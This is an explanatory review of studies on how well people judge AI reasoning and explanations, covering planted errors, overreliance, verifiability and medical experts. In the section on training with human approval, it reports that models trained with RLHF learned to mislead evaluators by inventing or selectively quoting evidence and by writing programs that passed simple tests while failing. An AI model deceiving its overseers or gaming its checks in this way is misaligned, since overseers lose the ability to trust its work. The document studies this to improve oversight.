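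Both methods give the reader more to go on than the AI's original reasoning. The first adds other attempts, and the second adds input from a better-informed checker. Zhu and colleagues tested the rewritten justifications only on AI raters. They also didn't compare the annotated justification with simply telling the reader the checker's conclusion, which might work just as well and would be much quicker to read.

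## Can people find the faulty step in an AI's reasoning?

Seeing an AI's reasoning can help people spot a wrong answer only if they notice what is wrong with the reasoning. Researchers can't tell whether people noticed from how often they accept the AI's answers, because someone can reject a wrong answer on a hunch or accept one after skimming past the error. Some researchers therefore plant errors at known places in the reasoning and ask people to find them.

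### A flawed chain and four tasks

Suppose someone asks an AI whether a clinic's vaccine will last until a delivery in two weeks. The clinic has 39 vials of ten doses each. It vaccinates 36 people a day, five days a week, and staff throw away any open vial at the end of the day. The AI answers that the vaccine will last:

1. The clinic vaccinates 36 people a day, five days a week.
2. That makes 36 × 5 = 190 people a week.
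3. Over two weeks, it vaccinates 380 people, so it needs 380 doses.
4. It has 39 × 10 = 390 doses.
5. Since 390 is more than 380, the vaccine will last.

Step 2 contains an arithmetic error, because 36 × 5 is 180. Anyone who redoes the multiplication will find it. With the correct figure, the clinic would need 360 doses by this reasoning, so 390 would still be enough.

The serious flaw is that step 3 assumes, without saying so, that no doses go to waste. Each day's 36 people use three vials and part of a fourth, so the clinic opens four vials a day and needs 40 for ten working days. It has 39 and will run short on the last day. If the chain had stated the assumption, a reader could have seen that it contradicts the question, but the error is easy to miss when the assumption is left out. A reader who corrects the slip and finds that 390 is still enough may end up more confident in the wrong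 answer.

Researchers have asked people to do four things with chains like this one: notice that there is an error, locate the step that contains it, name the type of error, and say which steps matter for what follows. People can succeed at one task and fail at another. In the clinic example, a reader who reports a calculation error in step 2 has noticed, located and named a real error but missed the one that makes the answer wrong.

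### Locating errors in short solutions

Lim and colleagues tested 50 students from courses taught by the project's principal investigator. GPT-5 solved short arithmetic, logic and factual research problems in six formats. The researchers kept 27 problems that it had solved correctly in every format, and the solutions averaged 3.8 steps. They planted a wrong calculation or a false premise in some of the solutions. Each student checked one problem in all six formats, some with an error and some without.

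| Format | Noticed the planted error | Picked the right step | Flagged a sound solution | Voted most helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, no reasoning requested | 25 of 26 | 15 of 25 | 3 of 24 | 3 |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22 of 24 | 21 of 22 | 2 of 26 | 11 |
| Several attempts and a majority vote | 43 of 46 | 30 of 41 | 13 of 104 | 0 |
| Plan, then its execution | 23 of 24 | 12 of 21 | 5 of 26 | 13 |
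| Subproblems solved in order | 24 of 26 | 19 of 21 | 5 of 24 | 11 |
| General template applied to the problem | 26 of 27 | 12 of 23 | 4 of 23 | 7 |

The third column includes only people who picked a step. Of these, 95.5% picked the right one when the reasoning was shown as plain steps, compared with 57.1% when it was shown as a plan and its execution, the format most students voted for. The false alarm rate on sound solutions was 7.7% with plain steps and 19.2% with the plan and its execution.

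The format made little difference to whether students noticed an error, which they did at least 92% of the time, but it mattered more for locating the error. If the trials were independent, chance would produce a difference in how often students located the error as large as that between plain steps and plans about four times in a thousand. This probably overstates the evidence, because these two formats stood out among the six compared. The difference in false alarms was only two against five, and chance would produce a difference at least that large about four times in ten.

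Students located errors almost as well in subproblems as in plain steps, so structure doesn't always seem to hide errors. Plans may have caused trouble because a wrong number in the plan can reappear in the execution, making two steps look faulty. The preference for plans was also slight, at 13 votes to 11. When the researchers asked which format made errors easiest to detect, plain steps came first.

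Students who located an error often misidentified its type. With plain steps, 10 of 21 chose the right type, and with plans none of 12 did. Some may have sensed that a step was odd without working out why, but the categories were also easy to confuse. For example, a false premise might look like a missing step.

People may not notice errors as often in ordinary use. Each student saw the same problem six times, so a wrong number in one version could stand out against the others. The students also knew they were looking for errors. They did not have to judge whether the final answer was right, and GPT-5's original answers were all correct. The study shows that people can often find a single planted error among about four steps, but it doesn't test whether finding it makes them better at deciding whether to accept an answer.

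Readers did worse when they couldn't compare versions. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) assigned each of 125 undergraduates to one format and gave them ten solutions to school arithmetic problems, each with four to seven steps. With plain text, students judged 73.5% of the solutions correctly and identified the faulty step 66.1% of the time. With an interactive diagram of the steps, the figures were 85.6% and 85.2%, which is further evidence that plain text isn't always best.

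Nine of every ten solutions in this experiment were wrong, so a student who called every solution wrong would have scored 90%, higher than any group's average. Each student saw only one correct solution, so the experiment also provides little evidence about how often students mistake correct solutions for wrong ones. Zhou and colleagues report the same overall test statistic for accuracy, location and response time, which is almost certainly a mistake for at least some of them. The statistics for the separate comparisons between formats do differ, and those comparisons favour the diagram over plain text.

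### Why missing steps are hard to see

Wrong calculations and false premises are visible in the text of an AI's reasoning. *Critical or Compliant?* compared visible errors like these with missing steps. Each of 800 participants saw a picture and a description of a social situation, an AI's verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable, and the AI's reasoning. The researchers left some of the reasoning intact and altered the rest by removing a necessary step, introducing a contradiction, or adding a detail found in neither the picture nor the description. Participants then said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

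The table shows how many people reported an error. The researchers counted a verdict as right if it matched the label in the collection of moral scenarios they used.

| Change to the reasoning | All verdicts | Right verdict | Wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | 4% | 27% |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 31% | 48% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 55% | 82% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 51% | 78% |

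People missed about 60% of the omissions but only about a third of the other errors. Readers can point to the sentence that contains a contradiction or an invented detail, but to notice an omission they have to work out what the conclusion requires and realise that the text doesn't include it. Readers also routinely fill gaps in other people's arguments, and they may assume a missing step was too obvious to state.

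Some participants may have seen the gap without regarding it as an error. A test of AI checkers suggests that the wording of the question matters. When researchers asked a checker the same general question as the participants, it caught 31% of omissions. When they gave it definitions of the three error types, it caught 79%, and its false alarm rate was 20% in both cases. Telling it to look for a missing premise raised detection to 90%, but it then flagged half of the intact chains. Part of the human difficulty may therefore come from not knowing what to look for, though the researchers did not try these instructions on people.

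Omissions were also the most common error in reasoning from six AI models in which no errors had been planted. The study's estimates of their frequency are hard to reconcile. One analysis found omissions in roughly 56% to 68% of reasoning chains, while a later check of a single model found errors of any kind in only 23%. Still, an overseer is likely to encounter many omissions, the errors people in this experiment were worst at finding.

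The last two columns of the table show that people reported more errors when the verdict was wrong, including in intact reasoning. Disagreeing with the verdict seems to have made them more inclined to find fault. But some of these apparent false alarms may have been justified, because if a verdict really is wrong, the argument for it must contain an error somewhere, even if the researchers didn't plant one.

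People who agreed more with the verdict also tended to trust the AI more, with a correlation of 0.82 (1 would be a perfect relationship). That alone can't show that agreement causes trust, but the researchers also varied whether the verdict was right. When the reasoning was intact, average trust was 4.45 out of 7 for right verdicts and 1.97 for wrong ones. People who saw flawed reasoning for a right verdict still gave trust ratings between 3.02 and 3.72. So people trusted flawed reasoning for a verdict they probably shared more than intact reasoning for one they probably rejected. This is a problem for oversight because people most need the reasoning to expose an error when a wrong answer seems right to them.

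The tone of the reasoning had a smaller effect. With confident wording, 40.5% of people reported an error, compared with 47.0% with neutral wording and 50.4% with hedged wording. These averages appear to include people who saw intact reasoning, so confident wording may have made people less willing to report errors in general, rather than worse at telling flawed reasoning from sound reasoning.

### Which steps matter?

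A reader who finds an error still has to decide whether it affects the answer. In the clinic example, the reader has to recognize that the slip in step 2 makes no difference. Lim and colleagues asked students which step led most directly to the answer and which introduced important support, then measured how much the students agreed. On a scale where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, scores ranged from 0.11 to 0.37 for the key step and from 0.05 to 0.48 for the supporting step. Low agreement doesn't prove that the students were wrong, since more than one step can be important, but they didn't all identify the same crucial step.

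Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell which sentences in a trace caused later ones. They used traces from two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, on easy arithmetic problems. They deleted one earlier sentence, kept everything else, and had the model write the next sentence again. An earlier sentence s(c) influences a later sentence s(t) if:

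M(q, all sentences before s(t)) ≉ M(q, the same sentences without s(c))

Here M is the sentence the model writes next, q is the original question, and ≉ means the two results differ in meaning. The researchers set the model to always choose its most likely next word, so that random variation couldn't cause the difference.

Eighty people with university degrees then answered 50 questions. Each question asked which one of four earlier sentences in the model's reasoning had influenced a later sentence. Participants also saw the beginning of what the model wrote when the influential sentence was missing. They chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody scored above 48%. At least 50% of people chose the same answer on half of the questions, but that answer was right only 40% of the time. Spending longer on a question didn't help.

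One question shows why the task is so difficult. The model is solving a problem in which James runs three 60-metre sprints, three times a week, and its trace includes the sentence "Each sprint is 60 meters." The question asks which earlier sentence led to this one. The right answer was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", because without it the model's next sentence began "So first, maybe I should find". A reader could easily choose an earlier sentence that restates the problem, since it includes the 60 metres. Deleting that sentence made no difference, probably because the original problem also gave the distance.

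Levy and colleagues conclude that people shouldn't take such a trace at face value as an account of the model's process. People may still be able to check the argument. A reader can see that the weekly distance depends on 60 metres per sprint without knowing which filler phrase prompted the model to mention it. Changing a sentence may also lead the model to the same answer by another route.

Readers' accuracy was 37.8% on traces from DeepSeek-R1 but only 20.9% on traces from Qwen-3, which is worse than guessing. How badly readers misjudge these influences seems to vary by model.

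### Longer traces

Four steps of reasoning fit on a screen, but a reasoning model can write hundreds. *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (Friedman, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of explanation length, though its longest explanation had only 150 words. Twenty-four professionals evaluated an AI's answers to 15 critical-thinking questions. Seven of the answers were wrong, and people caught an estimated 25% of these with short explanations, 54% with medium ones and 31% with long ones.

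Each of these figures rests on only two or three wrong answers on average, so differences between the questions could easily explain the pattern. The 95% intervals are wide, at 36% to 71% for medium explanations and 17% to 49% for long ones. The low detection rates are striking because Friedman and colleagues had changed only the final conclusion, so that it no longer matched the reasoning just above it. People often missed this mismatch even when the explanation was well under a page long.

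Experienced users also report difficulty following long traces. Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Chain Breaks*, surveyed nine people who knew reasoning models well and gave them a flawed trace to diagnose. Some looked first at the model's plan, others at key assumptions, and one at places where the model repeated itself. Many found the trace too long and repetitive. They lost track of which premises supported a conclusion when the model reversed itself or revised earlier steps. To check individual claims, they searched the web or relied on what they already knew.

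Chen and colleagues built a tool to help people find faulty steps in an AI's reasoning. It splits the reasoning into sentences, maps which sentences rely on which, checks factual claims against web sources, and uses a logic program to test whether conclusions follow. It then marks suspect steps in red and draws lines to the later steps they may have affected.

The researchers tested the tool on 13 traces containing 2,030 sentences. On average, it caught 80% of the faulty sentences, but only 31% of its flags were correct. At those rates, a trace with ten faulty sentences would get about 26 flags, of which eight would be correct. A simpler method, which just asked GPT-5 whether each sentence was wrong, caught 66% of the faulty sentences, and 43% of its flags were correct. Many of the tool's false alarms followed from a few early mistakes, because once it had wrongly flagged an important step,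 it also flagged later steps that relied on that step.

Sixteen people used the tool on two traces and rated its help in locating errors at 6.25 out of 7. One of them, a mathematics undergraduate, checked a 97-step calculation by following the red lines back from the final answer, and found a step where the model had borrowed from the thousands digit without reducing it. But the study had no comparison group working without the tool, and the researchers don't report how often users found the right step. Some users found the lines unreadable when many steps were connected, and one said that working out why a step was wrong still took a fair amount of reasoning.

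None of these experiments measured how often unaided readers find errors in traces hundreds of steps long. Students in the arithmetic experiment by Zhou and colleagues spent about 65 seconds on each plain-text solution, or roughly 12 seconds per step. At that pace, 300 steps would take about an hour. This is a rough extrapolation, and each step of a hard problem would probably take longer than a step of school arithmetic.

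False alarms could also accumulate. The 7.7% false-alarm rate for plain four-step solutions works out to about 2% per step if each step is equally likely to be wrongly flagged. At that rate, a reader would wrongly flag about six steps in a 300-step trace. This estimate is based on only two false alarms in 26 trials, and readers might well become less suspicious as a trace goes on, which would reduce false alarms but increase missed errors.

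Missing premises should also become harder to detect as traces get longer. In the clinic example, a reader can quickly see that no step mentions wasted doses. In a long trace, the model might have accounted for waste 200 steps earlier, so the reader would have to search the trace before concluding that the premise was missing.

A reader may not need to check every step. Working back from the answer, as the mathematics student did, can let them skip whole branches that the model abandoned. Long traces also sometimes include the model's own checks, which may reveal an error that a short solution would hide. But because the model may correct a mistake later, finding one faulty step doesn't necessarily show that the final answer is wrong. In the 97-step calculation, the model corrected several of its own mistakes.

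## Why do explanations lead people to accept wrong answers?

When people can't tell whether an AI's reasoning is sound, seeing an explanation usually makes them more likely to accept its answer, even when the answer is wrong.

Bansal and colleagues gave an early demonstration of this in 2021. In most previous experiments, the AI was more accurate than the participants, so an explanation could improve people's scores just by getting them to defer to the AI. Bansal and colleagues instead had people judge whether a text was positive or negative and answer logic questions, tasks on which people and the AI did about equally well. According to *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022), explanations in that study made people agree more with the AI's recommendations, whether right or wrong, even when humans had written the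 explanations. People did no better with explanations than with recommendations alone.

People can become more willing to accept an AI's answers (a change in bias, c) while remaining equally able to tell right answers from wrong ones (discrimination, d′). The proposed causes of overreliance differ in which of these they would affect.

### Explanations as a sign of competence

An explanation may persuade people even if they don't examine it. Someone who gives reasons usually knows something about the subject, and readers may assume the same of an AI.

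In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) had 308 people answer eight difficult factual questions, each with two possible answers. Participants had help from a fictional AI called Theta, whose responses the researchers had prepared with ChatGPT and the search tool Perplexity. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, links to three sources, both or neither, and participants saw each of these four formats once with a right answer and once with a wrong one. The d′ and c values below were calculated for this report from the study's acceptance rates.

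| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | −0.55 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | −0.79 |

The first two d′ values are negative because people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. Kim and colleagues had picked questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong. Explanations made people accept more answers of both kinds, while d′ rose slightly, by an amount that could easily be chance. So the explanations made people more willing to accept answers without making them worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, which they already did badly. Sources did help people tell them apart, probably because people could check the answers against the linked pages.

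Participants also rated how well each response justified its answer. With an explanation and no sources, the average was 5.52 out of 7 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones. When the answer was wrong, people would have asked a follow-up question 65% of the time if they saw only the answer, but 28% of the time if they saw an explanation. An overseer satisfied by an explanation may never ask the question that would expose the error.

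In their written comments, 28 participants said they had gone against Theta when it gave no explanation, and one found such answers "too hard to trust". Every participant saw answers with and without explanations, so the unexplained ones may have looked defective by comparison. Distrust of unexplained answers could therefore account for part of the effect, and that distrust might be weaker among people who never see explanations.

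The length of an explanation also affects how confident people are in an answer. In one experiment in Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, 179 people estimated how likely a language model's answers were to be right. The responses gave a long explanation (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), a short one (about 24 to 34 words), or no explanation, only a sentence such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]." People were most confident in answers with long explanations and least confident in those with none.

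The longer explanations did not help people tell which answers were right. People gave a right answer a higher probability than a wrong one about 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with the single sentence, where chance is 50%. A statistical test moderately favoured no real difference between the two. The models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones about 75% of the time, so it contained useful information that the explanations did not convey.

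Most of these participants lacked specialist knowledge of the subjects, so they were not in a good position to use an explanation's content. On the multiple-choice questions, those who rejected the model's answer and chose another were right only 33% of the time. The researchers had also prompted the models to sound sure or unsure regardless of the models' actual confidence, which would have made the text a worse guide than usual to whether an answer was right. The experiment is good evidence that longer text can persuade people who can't assess it, but not that readers in general ignore what an explanation contains.

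Kim and colleagues found that people accepted wrong answers less often when the explanations contradicted themselves, as three of the twelve did. One claimed that more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, then gave the populations as about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes it roughly half. People accepted 69.7% of wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones. The researchers did not plant the contradictions, so the three questions may have differed in other ways. If the contradictions caused the difference, their effect was modest, because people still accepted those answers more than two thirds of the time.

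### The effort of checking

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that overreliance may also be a choice about effort. Someone with an AI's recommendation can do the task themselves, check the recommendation, or just accept it. Accepting takes no effort but risks a mistake. On this account, an explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes checking much easier. Explanations in earlier studies may have failed to reduce overreliance because reading them took about as much work as the task itself, as when an AI answers a question about a passage and explains its answer in another passage.

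To test this, Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five experiments in which 731 people worked out which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI recommended an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone were in pilot studies. For some participants, it also highlighted its path through the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it carefully could see the mistake.

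In small and medium mazes, the highlighted path made no clear difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit. In the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, people accepted wrong exits less often when they saw the path. Their accuracy also rose, so they weren't just rejecting more of the AI's answers. The path saved them a long search in a large maze, but in a small one they could find the exit almost as quickly without it.

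The researchers then made the explanation harder to use by replacing the highlighted path with written directions such as "left, left, up, right". People accepted more wrong exits with the directions than with the highlights, and about as many as with no explanation. This also counts against the idea that people treat any explanation as a sign of competence, because they would then have accepted more wrong exits with the directions than with no explanation. When the researchers made errors more obvious by turning the path blue after it crossed a wall, overreliance fell to zero, though only 15 people saw that version.

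In a further experiment with 114 people, participants also accepted fewer wrong exits when each correct maze earned them 50 cents rather than one cent. The mazes and the AI's help were of the same kind in both cases, so people must have been able to catch some of the errors they accepted when the pay was lower.

If this account is right, people should check less as AI improves. Checking is worthwhile, roughly, when the chance of an error multiplied by the harm it would do is greater than the effort of checking. Someone who expects the AI to be wrong once in 100 times, instead of once in five, gains a twentieth as much from each check on average. An overseer may then have a good reason to stop checking, and so miss the rare error that matters most.

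However, mazes are an unusually favourable case, because in these experiments every wrong answer came with a visible flaw that took patience but no special knowledge to find. An overseer can spend a long time on a page of calculus and still not know whether it is right, so paying them more would not necessarily help.

Vasconcelos and colleagues compare the highlighted path to a chess program's display of how it expects the game to continue. This helps explain why professionals might benefit from an engine's continuations, which save them a great deal of calculation. But a continuation can be harder to check than a path through a maze, where the walls are visible. The flaw in a chess or Go continuation may be a reply that the engine has not displayed, so the player has to think of that reply before they can test it.

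### Explanations that can't settle the question

Some explanations don't give readers a way to check the AI's answer, however hard they try. Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the reader verify the answer. They think that, for a single decision, it matters much less whether the explanation shows how the AI actually reached its answer.

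One of their examples is the question of where Albert Einstein was born. The AI answers "Ulm, Germany" and highlights a supporting sentence from an encyclopedia article. A reader who trusts the source can confirm the answer in seconds.

In another example, the AI has to decide whether a film review is positive. The review praises the special effects and the theme but ends by calling the film terrible. The AI classifies it as positive and highlights the words that influenced it most. If the highlights fall on the praise, they may show accurately why the AI chose that answer, but they can't show that the review as a whole is positive. The person has to read the whole review to find that out, which is the task the AI was supposed to help with.

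Noticing that an explanation is bad may not help much either, because the answer may still be right, and a reader who suspends judgement has to solve the problem from scratch.

Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier studies by whether the explanations let people verify the AI's answer. In all five results where the explanations did, a person and an AI together did better than either alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, including both of Bansal and colleagues' tasks. In those three, the pair also did better than either alone when the person saw only the AI's recommendation and confidence.

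Fok and Weld already knew the studies' results when they decided which explanations were verifiable. Some of their classifications are debatable. They counted an AI's written arguments about long documents as unverifiable in one study, but as verifiable in another where people could interact with the AI. Their argument would be stronger if independent raters had classified the explanations without knowing the results.

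Whether people can use an explanation to check an answer also depends on the question. Fok and Weld imagine a maze with three exits, where the AI has to say which is nearest. Showing a path to one exit proves that it can be reached, but not that the others are farther away. To prove that, the AI would have to show the shortest path to all three. Much real advice also compares options, such as which medical treatment to choose or which move is best in a Go position. An argument for the recommended option alone doesn't show that it is better than the others.

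*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI's explanation with material people could use to check an answer. The 162 participants judged 15 details an AI had extracted from news articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place or what its main finding was. About 30% of the details were wrong. One group could open the whole article, another saw three passages a search program had matched to the answer, and a third saw a language model's explanation but not the article. The last four columns below give approximate values calculated from the study's accuracy and overall acceptance rates.

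| Shown with the answer | Seconds per answer | Accuracy | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 91% | 26% | 1.97 | −0.35 |
| Retrieved passages | 33.0 | 83.1% | 84% | 19% | 1.87 | −0.07 |
| AI explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 98% | 60% | 1.83 | −1.15 |

People with the AI explanation were the fastest, but they accepted well over half of the wrong answers. Irons and colleagues conclude that the explanations encouraged inappropriate reliance, and the groups showed a large, statistically significant difference in how many errors they caught. Yet overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, and d′, which measures how well people tell right answers from wrong ones, was nearly the same in all three. The explanation mainly made people more willing to accept answers. The passages had a smaller, opposite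 effect and led people to reject more right answers, perhaps because three passages did not always contain the necessary information. For a medical database, where a false entry could do harm, the passages would be the better choice.

The similar d′ values may make the explanations look better than they were. The researchers had asked the language model to justify every answer, but it could see the article and sometimes explained why an answer was wrong. Participants could catch those errors by accepting its verdict, without judging the answer themselves. They also had some reason to trust it, because they were told that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct. People might be more cautious if they knew that the AI had been told to justify every answer.

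Many people don't check an AI's answer even when they can. In the study by Kim and colleagues, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a source gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but didn't open any. More careful people probably open more sources, so opening them may not explain the whole difference. Even 37% is low, given that the linked pages were relevant and mostly accurate.

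### Training on human approval

Training can also make wrong answers more convincing. Developers often improve chatbots through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the developers train the first model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. If the people giving feedback miss an error, a wrong answer that looks right scores as well as a right one.

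Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this on small models in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Some models answered questions about long passages and argued for their answers, and another wrote programs. Paid evaluators judged work the models produced before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), with three minutes for each question and ten for each program.

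| Task and source of the training signal | Change in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate before | Evaluators' error rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar arguments | +6.0 | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | +9.4 | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The training barely changed how often the models were right, but evaluators accepted more of their answers. On questions that a model got wrong both before and after training, the share of answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% in the first setup and from 46.7% to 70.2% in the second.

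Here the evaluators' judgement did get worse. For programs, approval and the error rate both rose by about 14 points while correctness hardly changed, so almost all of the extra approvals must have gone to programs that didn't work. In the first setup with questions, the error rate rose by much more than approval did, which means evaluators also rejected more right answers. They did worse than a coin toss. If they had only become more willing to accept answers in general, they would not have rejected more right ones.

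The evaluators' comments suggest how the models misled them, although no one had instructed the models to deceive anyone. Some arguments invented evidence or quoted it selectively, and others were consistent but false. The trained models' programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes people usually look for.

The programming result is partly due to the study's design. Wen and colleagues rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests, to imitate evaluators who wrote only two or three simple tests, so the training gave no reward for handling harder cases. The question-answering results are harder to dismiss, because one of them used ordinary preferences from a public site where people compare chatbots. But the models were tiny by current standards, and the evaluators had little time. Training that also made the models more accurate would leave fewer errors for evaluators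 to miss.

Zhu and colleagues found a similar pattern at one stage of Tulu's training, although the model's accuracy improved greatly overall. Before the model was trained on preferences between answers, AI raters who read the justification caught 72% of the grade-school maths errors they had initially missed. After that training, they caught 60%. Human readers might not be misled in the same way.

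### Performance with and without explanations

Two reviews that pool results from many experiments address whether explanations help people and AI perform better together. They report differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages measured in standard deviations.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference to either comparison. Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that the field should pay less attention to explanations and more to how people and AI divide the work.

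In their newer review, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone used AI agents to find and analyse 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). Unlike in the earlier review, the improvement over people alone was larger when the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002).

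That doesn't show that explanations improved anyone's judgement. Someone who is right 60% of the time can gain 20 percentage points by accepting every answer from an AI that is right 80% of the time. If explanations encourage people to defer to a better AI, they will raise performance even if people catch none of the AI's errors. The experiments with explanations may also have differed from the others in their tasks or participants. Vaccaro and colleagues call the analysis exploratory, did not correct it for the number of factors they tested, and do not claim that explanations caused the gains.

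In the 2024 review, results depended more clearly on whether the people or the AI were better at the task. People working with an AI outperformed both the AI alone and people alone when the people were better (g = 0.46), but fell short of the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). One study in the review shows both outcomes with an AI that was 73% accurate. People identifying birds were 81% accurate alone and 90% with the AI. People spotting fake hotel reviews were 55% accurate alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept every answer the AI gave.

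Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at deciding when to trust an AI. But Berger and colleagues found no such difference between high and low performers on the same task. Another possible reason the bird and hotel review results differ is that a person can compare a bird's markings with its supposed species, while a fake review may contain no sign that it is fake.

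## Do experts judge an AI's reasoning better than non-experts?

The Go players who improved were professionals, while most people in the experiments on overreliance had no special knowledge of what they were judging. Displayed reasoning may help only people who know enough to check it. A doctor who reads that a mole has an irregular border can check whether it does and decide whether that matters, while someone without training has to trust the AI on both points.

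But experts may need the reasoning less, because they often have their own answer to compare with the AI's. Busy experts may also skim the reasoning or skip it. In the exam study by Palod and colleagues, participants who already knew how to solve a problem did best when they saw only the answer.

### Lay people and doctors

The best evidence comes from medicine. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested both experts and non-experts. In their first experiment, 623 people without medical training looked at 12 photographs of skin and decided whether each showed a melanoma (a dangerous cancer) or an ordinary mole. An AI classified ten of the 12 correctly.

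One group saw only the AI's prediction and its confidence. The other groups also saw a heat map of the regions that had influenced the prediction, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation. GPT-4V, a language model that can interpret images, wrote these explanations after a different model had made the predictions, so they were post-hoc. The table shows the change in people's accuracy, in percentage points, once they had the AI's help.

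| Shown with the prediction | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

There were only two possible answers, so anyone who answered wrongly when the AI was wrong had agreed with it. Compared with the prediction alone, the written explanation increased agreement by a further 4.8 points when the AI was right and 6.5 points when it was wrong. The explanation made people more likely to accept the AI's answers, but there was no sign that it helped them tell which ones were right.

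Overall accuracy still rose most with the written explanation, by 7.7 points, because the AI was right five times out of six. At these rates, the explanation would raise average accuracy whenever the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. But an overseer whose job is to catch the AI's errors would catch fewer of them with the explanation.

In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians had to name the skin disease in a photograph without a list of options. Without the AI, their first choice was right 11.5% of the time. Accuracy rose by 25.8 percentage points with the AI's prediction alone and by 17.7 with the written explanation, though that difference could be due to chance. Wrong predictions hardly changed the physicians' accuracy, whatever explanation came with them. Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians can resist an AI's errors.

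However, the AI's wrong predictions could have lowered the physicians' accuracy only slightly. Each physician saw about 2.5 wrong predictions, and at their usual rate they would have diagnosed only about 0.3 of those cases correctly without the AI. A physician who replaced their own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong one would appear unaffected, because their accuracy would not change.

Xu and colleagues also gave the harder task to 320 medical students, who were more often "deferential" than the physicians. Xu and colleagues called participants deferential if they were right only on cases where the AI was right. A student who ignored the AI but knew too little to diagnose the cases it got wrong would also meet this definition, so the students may have known less than the physicians rather than trusted the AI more.

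There is better evidence that physicians used the explanations when rating their confidence. The correlation between physicians' confidence and their accuracy was 0.49 with written explanations and 0.08 without AI. When the AI was wrong, the same kind of explanation made lay people's confidence a worse guide to their accuracy. In Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, lead author Orson Xu says that clinicians check an explanation against a diagnosis they already have in mind, while non-experts may use it to form their opinion.

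### Explanations of medical images

Clinicians can be misled on tasks they do well. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who work in hospitals. According to The Hospitalist, the clinicians read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. One group of 226 clinicians saw the AI's predictions with image-based explanations, and another group of 231 saw the predictions without them.

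Normal predictions with explanations raised clinicians' accuracy by 4.4 points over working alone. Predictions that the researchers had systematically biased lowered it by 11.3 points, and the explanations did not reduce the harm. Explanations of this kind typically show which parts of an image influenced a model but not what it inferred from them, so even a specialist can check only part of the reasoning. In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Jabbour told Michigan Medicine that researchers still need better tools for explaining why a model made a decision.

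Physicians working outside their specialty are an intermediate case. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) found that these physicians benefited from correct advice. But people who simply agree with the AI more often will also benefit when its advice is correct, so this does not show that the explanations helped the physicians judge the advice.

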